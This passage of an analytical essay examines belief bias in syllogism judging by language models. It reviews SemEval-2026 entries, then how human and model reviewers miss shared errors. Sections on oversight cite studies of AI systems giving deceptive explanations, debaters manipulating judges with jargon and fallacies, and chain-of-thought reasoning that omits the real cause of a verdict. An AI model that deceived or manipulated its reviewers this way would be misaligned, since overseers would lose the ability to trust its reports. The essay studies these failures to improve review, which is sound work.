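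The English test had 191 syllogisms, so single errors decided the ranking. In the leaderboard that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce, the system in 12th place has 97.91% accuracy, a TCE of 0.02 and a score of 95.81. The system just below it has 99.48% accuracy, a TCE of 1.06 and a score of 57.68. The first system made four mistakes and the second made one. The four mistakes lowered the score only slightly because there was one in each group, which left the four accuracies almost equal.

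Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, asked what TCE an unbiased system would get. Suppose it judges every group with the same accuracy *a*, and that each group has *N* items. Chance still makes the measured accuracies differ. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 100 × √(2*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*) points, and the average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times that. The expected TCE is therefore about

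200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*))

For an accuracy of 98% and 48 items per group, this comes to 2.3, which is enough to lower the score to about 45. Kartáč and colleagues also compared the real entries with simulated unbiased systems, and only four entries in subtask 1 had a TCE significantly above what chance would produce. The others may still be biased, since a test with 48 items per group can easily miss a small effect. A larger test would not fix the score, because even with 1,000 items, one mistake by an otherwise perfect system lowers it by more than 15 points.

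The criticism seems right to me as arithmetic, and it means that the accuracies and TCEs are more informative than the ranks.

### Who or what does the judging

Three of the teams did not let the language model judge the argument. Muhamad and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in plain "all X are Y" sentences, which a short program parsed and checked against the table. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, extracted the form with pattern matching and a language model, then checked it against the same kind of table. Kartáč and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters write formulas for the theorem prover Prover9.

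Other teams trained a model to judge validity directly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders in place of real things. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small text classifier on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of which a program had generated from the 256 syllogistic forms, sometimes with symbols in place of nouns. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Flan-T5-large, a Google model with under a billion parameters, on English syllogisms, logical notation and combinations of the two.

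| English test (subtask 1) | What gives the verdict | Accuracy | TCE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | Table | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fu and colleagues | Table | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Trained classifier | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned model | 96.3 | 2.15 | 44.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Theorem prover | 95.3 | 3.21 | 39.1 |
| Abi Akl and colleagues | Fine-tuned model | 90.6 | 8.55 | 27.8 |

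The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because at least nine of the 35 entries had one and Gemini 3 Flash got 98.4% when it judged the arguments directly. Rewriting the arguments therefore corrected about three of its answers. Shaikh and colleagues' classifier reached 100% even without the bias penalties they had designed. Its training data covered every form, so it may have learned which forms are valid. That is enough for this task, but the score is little evidence of how the classifier would judge a kind of argument that wasn't in its training data.

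Li and colleagues also report 100% accuracy after combining their model, which made seven mistakes, with a stronger one that made only one. The two models must have disagreed on eight items, so the result depends on knowing which one of the stronger model's eight answers to change.

Converting sentences to symbols does not help a model that processes symbols poorly. Flan-T5-large scored 90% after training on the English sentences and 61% after training on the first-order formulas alone. The best entry from Abi Akl and colleagues had earlier training on another logic dataset and took English and formulas together as input. Its ranking score was slightly higher than that of an English-only version (27.80 against 27.74), but its accuracy was lower (90.6% against 93.2%). A formulas-only version with the same earlier training had a ranking score almost as high, 26.5, but an accuracy of 66%.

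Kartáč and colleagues ran a more useful comparison on 500 of the training syllogisms, keeping the model fixed and changing its task.

| Task given to Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | TCE |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the English argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Judge the argument after translation into formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Translate the argument for Prover9 to judge | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The model could write down the logical form of nearly every argument, including many that it misjudged when asked directly, so its errors did not come from misreading the sentences. Familiar content was probably a large part of the cause, since other Qwen models of similar size show content effects. Keeping that content out of the judgement removed most of the errors.

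The middle row prevents a stronger conclusion. The formulas still contained words such as "bird" as category names, so belief could have influenced the model there too, or the model may be poor at working with formulas. Testing it on the same formulas with letters in place of the words would distinguish the two explanations, because belief could not cause any remaining errors.

In an early experiment by Muhamad and colleagues, accuracy rose from 92.1% on the original text to 99.0% on standard syllogistic sentences. But the rewriting also replaced awkward phrases with "all", "no" and "some", so removing the content may not explain the whole gain. They attribute some of Gemini's errors to plausible conclusions and others to expressions such as "a number of", which would be hard whatever the topic.

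### How translation fails

Akinfaderin and Diallo's system got the penguin syllogism wrong. The model that extracted the form treated "class of birds" as a different term from the "birds" in the conclusion. That left four terms and no link between the premises and the conclusion, so the prover returned "invalid". Another argument began "There are no humans that are not made of glass". This means that all humans are made of glass, but the model classified it as a "no" statement.

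Errors like these mostly turn valid arguments into invalid ones. Few forms are valid, so a mistake in copying a form usually produces an invalid one, whether or not the original was valid. This explains why the prover erred towards rejecting arguments in the results above, where it accepted only 52% of valid ones.

It doesn't explain why there were so many. Akinfaderin and Diallo blame translation, but the small Qwen3 model translated well enough for 96% accuracy on syllogisms from the same training set. A third example they print points to a fault in the logic. All roses are flowers, under no circumstances is a flower a tree, so some trees are not roses. This is AEO in figure 4, which is valid only if trees exist. Their published formulas add the existence of the first term in each "all" or "no" statement, here roses and flowers. Trees come last in their premise, so nothing guarantees that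 there are any, and the prover will answer "invalid" even if the translation is perfect. (Their full system avoids most such errors by consulting the prover only when five language-model classifiers split three to two.)

The notation also affects the results. Kartáč and colleagues had the model write its formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, and converted them to Prover9's notation with fixed rules. When the model wrote Prover9's notation directly, 18% of the formulas had syntax errors. Accuracy fell to 86%, and the TCE rose to 12.2 even though syntax errors are unrelated to belief.

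Some apparent failures are disagreements about the correct answer. Kartáč and colleagues attribute ten of their system's 21 errors on the 500 training syllogisms to wrong labels, nine to differences between kinds of logic, and only two to clear mistakes by the system. Classing the nine as differences in logic is generous to the system in five cases, which contain premises such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant". The system read this as "some flowers are not plants", but in ordinary English it means that no flower is a plant.

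The labels are harder to defend in another case, which Muhamad and colleagues present as an example of plausibility misleading Gemini. The argument is that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The official answer is "invalid", because the premises share the term "bikes" and a proper syllogism does not repeat the shared term in its conclusion. But the task assumes that every category has members, so if every bike is a vehicle, some vehicles must be bikes. Gemini's answer, "valid", is correct by the usual definition of validity. The table-based program was marked correct because it rejects anything that isn't a proper syllogism, so its 100% score partly measures agreement with that convention.

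### Other languages and irrelevant premises

Translation into logic became less reliable outside English. Muhamad and colleagues' program got 96.9% on the multilingual test when Gemini extracted the form from the original language, about the same as Gemini judging directly. Most errors occurred because different English terms had been translated as the same word. In an argument about dogs, canines and poodles, the French version used "chien" for both dogs and canines, so the premise "every dog is a canine" became "every dog is a dog". This left the argument with only two terms, and the program rejected it, although it was still valid because its conclusion now repeated its first premise. When Gemini first put the logical structure into English, accuracy rose to 100%.

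Translating a syllogism into English first helps only if the translator is good. Kartáč and colleagues tested this on their own translations of the 500 training syllogisms.

| Translator into English | Accuracy | TCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.4% | 2.5 |
| None | 90.7% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.2% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.8% | 7.1 |
| Tiny Aya (3.35 billion parameters) | 67.4% | 23.6 |

The small Qwen3 model scored 83.0% when asked to judge the multilingual arguments directly, a point below its result in English. The change of language affected its accuracy much less than having to give the verdict itself.

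Shaikh and colleagues avoided translating at test time on subtask 3. They generated nearly 390,000 training examples in the 12 languages, translating the nouns automatically and using fixed sentence patterns for "all", "no" and "some". Their classifier scored 100%. They credit part of this to training examples that used symbols in place of nouns, but models trained with and without these examples differed by only one or two answers on the test, and sometimes the model without them did better.

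A prover can partly solve the problem of irrelevant premises. Once Prover9 has found an argument valid, Kartáč and colleagues remove one premise at a time and run it again. If the proof fails, the conclusion depends on that premise. On English arguments, this method had an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed and wrongly chosen premises) of 88%, compared with 73% when the language model chose the premises from the formulas.

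The combination of several languages and irrelevant premises was much harder. One team judged every argument correctly, but the runner-up scored 90.1%. The entry from Shaikh and colleagues had 89.1% accuracy and a TCE of 2.9. In later tests, one of their models improved from 84.4% to 89.1% when they gave it an English translation of the same test, and its TCE fell from 8.2 to 2.2. A higher TCE in another language may therefore reflect difficulty with the language rather than stronger beliefs.

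### Arguments in ordinary prose

This method suits syllogisms unusually well because a table with 24 entries settles every case. Arguments in general have no such table, and no program can decide the validity of every argument in first-order logic. Theorem provers can still handle many of them if a person or program writes the right formulas.

Belief can affect the result again at that point. Consider the argument "Members get the discount. Priya got the discount. So Priya is a member." The argument is invalid if the first sentence means that all members get the discount, but valid if it means that only members do. Both readings are natural, and a model that already believes Priya is a member may choose the second. The prover will then correctly confirm that the formalized argument is valid, and the result will look more trustworthy than the model's own opinion. A model can also add unstated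 premises that it believes. The model that defended an argument about cows by adding "a bird is not a mammal" could just as easily have added that premise to a set of formulas.

The competition provides little evidence of biased translation. Akinfaderin and Diallo's prover overturned 11 correct majority verdicts, eight of them on arguments with implausible content, but over the whole dataset it accepted slightly more of the implausible valid arguments than of the plausible ones. Kartáč and colleagues tried to prevent such bias by having the model translate one sentence at a time, so that it wrote the formulas for the premises before it received the conclusion. Translating the whole argument at once worked just as well, with 95.8% accuracy and a TCE of 2.1.

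However, those sentences nearly always state whether they are about all, some or none of a category, so belief can have little effect on how they are translated. The precaution might matter more for a newspaper column or a legal brief. To test this, a researcher could translate matched variants of a passage and replace the names in the resulting formulas with letters. If the formulas still differed, content would have affected the translation, even if the prover made no mistakes.

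## Detecting errors that a human reviewer would share

A person who checks a model's reasoning may have the same bias as the model. Suppose a model accepts 30% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. If a reviewer misses 20% of the model's errors, whatever the topic, the model and reviewer both accept 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of these arguments. If the reviewer shares the model's bias and misses 90% of these errors, they both accept 27%.

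Lampinen and colleagues give the 90% figure for people in the experiments by Evans and colleagues. It fits the first experiment, but in the other two, people accepted about two thirds of these arguments. At that rate, 20% would get through.

Review also changes which errors remain. Suppose the model accepts 5% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions. Suppose also that the reviewer accepts 10% of such arguments and 67% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, roughly as people did in the two later experiments.

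| 1,000 invalid arguments of each kind | Model accepts | Model and reviewer accept |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible conclusion | 300 | 201 |
| Implausible conclusion | 50 | 5 |

The reviewer removes most of the errors with implausible conclusions but only a third of those with plausible ones, so the share of errors with plausible conclusions rises from 86% before the review to 98% after it.

These figures assume that, among arguments with plausible conclusions, the reviewer is no more likely to make a mistake on the ones the model gets wrong. But people and models tend to find the same syllogisms hard. Suppose that half of the arguments are hard, and the model accepts 50% of them and the reviewer 90%. For the easier half, the rates are 10% and 44%. The averages are still 30% and 67%, but about 25% of the arguments are now accepted by both.

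### People checking a model's reasoning

In the 1983 experiments, people judged arguments without seeing anyone else's verdict. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, set a task closer to reviewing. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a described situation and a model's step-by-step moral judgement of it, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

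| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Of these errors, a missing step is most like an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion, which often needs only one more true premise to become valid. Readers may supply that premise without noticing. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that people thought the missing steps were too obvious to mention.

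People who agreed more with the model's judgement reported fewer errors (r = −0.29). Agreement may have made them less likely to notice errors, but noticing errors may also have lowered their agreement, since the researchers asked about errors before asking about agreement. Park and colleagues say they have not shown that agreement reduces attention.

People pay some attention to logic when they read a model's explanations. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate headlines and trivia before and after seeing a verdict from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but they were less persuasive when they did not support the verdict. The study calls this support "validity", but it may have measured something looser, since the researchers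 also had GPT-4 estimate whether the public would think each premise supported the verdict. One printed example has its labels reversed, treating "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct reply, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

Belief seems to have a larger influence when people have strong opinions. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports experiments in which agreement with the reader's beliefs affected ratings of a political argument's quality about three times as much as the quality itself did. Those arguments did not come with a model's verdict. A model's text can also change what the reviewer believes. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), reasons written by language models for or against a statement raised or lowered people's ratings of its plausibility.

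People's ratings of an argument's logic can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments containing fallacies averaged 3.35 when labelled as written by a person, 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI, and 3.37 when labelled "written by a human with AI assistance". Reviewers may therefore be lenient with a colleague's document that a model helped to draft. The study used deliberately neutral topics and did not vary how believable the conclusions were.

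None of these studies varied both the validity of a model's argument and the plausibility of its conclusion, so none provides a figure to replace the 90% in the example. People might accept more invalid arguments than they did in 1983 if they see the verdict "valid", and fewer if they are told to look for faults. Reviewers' training could also matter. In a small study, *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), readers without training in logic often overlooked the logic of the texts they rated. An experiment to find the missing figure would show reviewers all four combinations of validity and plausibility, each with a model's verdict that is right half the time.

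### Showing the reviewer both sides

One remedy is to give the reviewer arguments against the model's answer as well as for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. A gain confined to the wrong answers is easy to miss, because an 8-point gain on a quarter of the questions raises overall accuracy by only 2 points. In their second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

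*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared both-sides explanations with other kinds. The participants were high school graduates, who were given maths, physics and chemistry exam problems too hard for them to solve, along with a model's answer that was correct half of the time. The third column is calculated from the published accuracies.

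| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the last condition helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not support this, because the reasoning trace led to exactly the same accuracy. The trace made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. With 25 people per condition and eight problems each, even the 6.6-point difference between these two conditions and showing the answer alone could be due to chance. Arguments on both sides did make people more cautious, which is useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right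 one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a reviewer's prior beliefs. The researchers chose obscure scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single advocate, who argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, produced no gain (51% before, 49% after). Debate had a mixed effect on model judges.

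Debate also gives each side a chance to manipulate the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed a crime. Techniques such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them. Logical fallacies alone shifted verdicts by an estimated 7.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0. The study used only debates in which the technique had changed at least one language model's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

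All of these were questions of fact or judgement. When the question is whether an argument is valid, a critic can offer a counterexample, which is much harder to fake.

### Errors that models share with each other

A second model is a cheaper reviewer than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

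In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option will attract anyone who is unsure, but that doesn't make a second model more useful as a check. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

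How often two models agree when both are wrong is not a useful measure for judgements of validity, because there are only two possible answers and two wrong models must agree. It is more useful to compare how often both are wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. If two models each misjudge 10% of arguments and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of arguments, and the second will catch nine tenths of the first one's errors. If both are wrong on 6%, the second will catch only four tenths.

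Correlations between forecasting errors are often quoted, but they can also mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and the same for every forecaster, so errors can correlate even when the forecasts are independent. If outcomes were split evenly, two forecasters whose guesses varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have errors with a correlation of 0.86. The 0.77 therefore does not show that the models think alike, and the figure for people probably comes from a different kind of question or calculation.

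There is more direct evidence that belief affects models when they act as judges. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues told models to rate only the rhetoric of an argument. The models still scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs higher than a well-made argument against it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that when models judged answers about images, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Researchers use the term "fallacy oversight" for a judge's tendency to ignore broken reasoning when the final result is right, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes.

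Missing steps are the error that people overlook most, and models are also weak at detecting them. Park and colleagues tested six models, which caught 30% to 68% of missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. Detection of missing steps rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt that listed the kinds of error, while false alarms stayed at 20% of the sound reasoning. With a prompt that asked specifically about missing steps, detection rose to 90%, but false alarms rose to half of the sound reasoning.

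### Matched variants

To find out whether a model has a belief bias, a tester can give it matched variants of an argument and see whether its verdict changes. This test does not rely on anyone's impression of the model's reasoning.

For each pair, the tester writes one version with a plausible conclusion and one with an implausible one. The cigarette syllogisms do this by swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things", so both versions contain the same words. A swap can work for conclusions such as "all X are Y" and "some X are not Y", whose truth may depend on the order of the terms. "No X are Y" and "some X are Y" mean the same in either order, so the tester has to replace a noun instead, preferably with one of similar length and familiarity. Half of the pairs should be valid, and the model should see each version in a separate conversation.

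Suppose that a tester runs 200 pairs and the model gives both versions the same verdict in 170. In 24 pairs it calls the plausible version valid and the implausible one invalid, a flip towards belief. In the other 6 it does the reverse. If content made no difference, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results, compares them:

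(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324 / 30 = 10.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 10.8 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. The effect is (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 14.

The pairing makes this test sensitive because hard forms are equally hard in both versions. Random variation in the answers also has little effect on the result, since it produces flips in both directions. But the test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester makes 200 pairs from ten templates, one odd template could account for 20 flips, so the pairs should cover many forms and topics.

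As with the CE, a model that calls everything valid passes this test. A very accurate model flips too rarely for 200 pairs to provide much evidence. Even if every flip goes towards belief, the exact version of the test needs six to reach significance. With no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

### Consistency without an answer key

Real arguments usually come without a list of correct answers. A tester can still use matched variants to detect errors without judging any of the arguments, because two arguments of the same form are either both valid or both invalid. If the verdicts on a pair differ, exactly one is wrong. In the example, the verdicts differ on 30 pairs, so at least 30 of the 400 verdicts (7.5%) are wrong.

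This is only a minimum, since the other 170 pairs may contain any number of errors that appear in both versions. A model that confuses "all A are B" with "all B are A" will do so whether the terms are letters, nonsense words or real nouns. Answers can also agree because a model gives the same answer almost every time, like the small model in the tests by Poddar and colleagues that rejected almost everything.

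If a model accepts the plausible version of an argument and rejects the implausible one, the disagreement doesn't show whether it accepted an invalid argument or rejected a valid one. A version with letters in place of the familiar terms is a natural tie-breaker, but some models handle letters badly.

Variants can help the reviewer as well as the model. In the third 1983 experiment, people accepted 67% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 6% of those with implausible ones. If a reviewer shown an implausible version of each argument also accepted only 6% of the invalid ones, the share of bad arguments that both model and reviewer miss in the opening example would fall from 20% to about 2%. But people also rejected 47% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions, compared with 9% of those with plausible ones, so a reviewer who saw only the implausible versions would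 reject almost half of the good arguments.

The reviewer can largely avoid this problem by requiring a counterexample before rejecting an argument, such as an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. But failing to find one doesn't prove the argument is valid, because the reviewer may not have looked hard enough.

### Disagreement among models

When several models judge the same argument, a close vote can be a sign that the argument needs a more careful check. FregeLogic, Akinfaderin and Diallo's system for the SemEval competition, takes the majority verdict of five classifiers. Each classifier combines one of three open models with one of four prompts. When the vote is 3 to 2, the system uses the result from a solver called Z3 instead.

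The five classifiers alone were right on 93.4% of the 960 training syllogisms, and adding the solver raised this to 94.3%. The solver reversed the majority in 30 of the 76 close votes, 19 times correctly and 11 times wrongly.

A close vote is a good sign that the majority may be wrong. The published figures imply that the majority was wrong in just over a third of close votes, compared with about 4% of the other 884 cases. But because the other cases are far more numerous, they account for about 36 of the full system's roughly 55 errors. In those 36, at least four of the five classifiers agreed on the wrong answer, so the system did not send those arguments to the solver.

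The accuracies Akinfaderin and Diallo report don't support their explanation that close votes indicate content bias, with plausibility affecting some models' answers but not others'.

| Accuracy | Five classifiers | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Valid, implausible | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Invalid, plausible | 90.2% | 94.5% |
| Invalid, implausible | 91.9% | 93.5% |

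The CE of the five classifiers is only 0.008, so there was almost no belief bias for the solver to correct. Their main weakness was accepting too many invalid arguments, whether or not the conclusion was plausible. The solver tends to reject too many arguments, which partly offset this weakness but lowered accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions. The figures may slightly overstate the system's performance, because the researchers chose its design using the same 960 syllogisms they tested it on.

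A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. Three open models with different prompts are less varied than they look. A human reviewer who finds the same conclusions plausible as the models do adds less than another independent vote would.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that models acting as judges were influenced by labels showing who had written a text and when, but often didn't mention these labels in their reasons. Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the hint is a sentence such as "My friend says the answer is B", where B is wrong. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has omitted a cause of the answer.

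Matched variants allow a similar test for belief bias. If a model's verdict changes with the content, but its reasoning in both versions mentions only logical form, that reasoning does not fully explain the verdict. A reader would need to see both versions to detect this.

A reviewer who wants to know whether the argument is valid can avoid this problem by checking the proof, which is good or bad however the model arrived at it. If the verdict is "valid", the reviewer can check that each step follows from numbered premises. If it is "invalid", the reviewer can check that the model has described a possible situation with true premises and a false conclusion. Reading the reasoning for general good sense is not enough, because it would miss the unstated premise in the argument about cows, that a bird is not a mammal. In the study by Park and colleagues, 60% of people failed to notice this kind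 of missing step. Participants also noticed fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident (40.5%) than when it had neutral wording (47.0%).

### Internal probes

Researchers with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from those activations whether an argument is valid. This may catch cases where the model has information about the argument's logical form that its answer doesn't reflect. A probe can't help when the activations carry the wrong information too, and outsiders can't use one on commercial models they can access only through a company's service.

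A probe can also have the bias it is supposed to detect. The models studied so far represent validity and plausibility along similar directions, so a probe trained mostly on belief-consistent arguments could score well by detecting plausibility instead of validity. Its accuracy on belief-violating arguments is therefore more informative. Even high accuracy on belief-violating syllogisms would not show that the probe works on a newspaper column.

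### A procedure for an argument in ordinary prose

Suppose a local newspaper columnist writes, "No bridge that passed this year's inspection was built before 1970. The Mill Street bridge dates from 1962, so it failed." A model labels the argument valid. The reviewer has seen rust on the bridge and finds the conclusion easy to believe. But the argument is invalid, because the bridge may not have been inspected this year.

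The checks above can be combined as follows:

1. Before looking at the model's verdict, the reviewer writes down whether they believe the conclusion. A verdict that agrees with this belief needs the most careful check.
2. The reviewer lists the premises and the conclusion in the column's own words, and puts any unstated premise on a separate list. "Someone inspected the Mill Street bridge this year" belongs on the second list.
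3. The reviewer, or a model, rewrites the argument about something else and keeps the wording as close as possible, aiming for true premises and a false conclusion. One such version is "Nobody who passed the driving test last year was under ten. My niece is six, so she failed." The niece never took the test, so the argument is invalid as written.
4. Two or more models from different developers judge the original and the variants in separate conversations. Any disagreement sends the argument back for a closer look, but agreement does not clear it.
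5. The reviewer asks for a proof or a counterexample and checks every step for a premise that is not on the first list. If the argument is simple enough, a solver can check the proof.
6. The reviewer decides which of the unstated premises the column entitles a reader to add.

The last step needs human judgement, and a mistake there can make the others unreliable. Suppose that a model translates "failed" as "did not pass". The argument is then valid, a solver will confirm it, and every model will give the same verdict on every variant in letters. The results won't reveal the mistake, because all of these checks start from the same translation. The driving-test version exposes it only because it keeps the original English.

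The rest of the column determines whether the added premise is fair. If an earlier paragraph says the council inspected every bridge in town this year, the writer didn't need to repeat it, and the argument is sound enough. Someone who already thinks the bridge is unsafe may add the premise without looking for that paragraph. This step should therefore go to a person who doubts the conclusion, or to two people who disagree about it, and they should be asked only whether the column says someone inspected the bridge.
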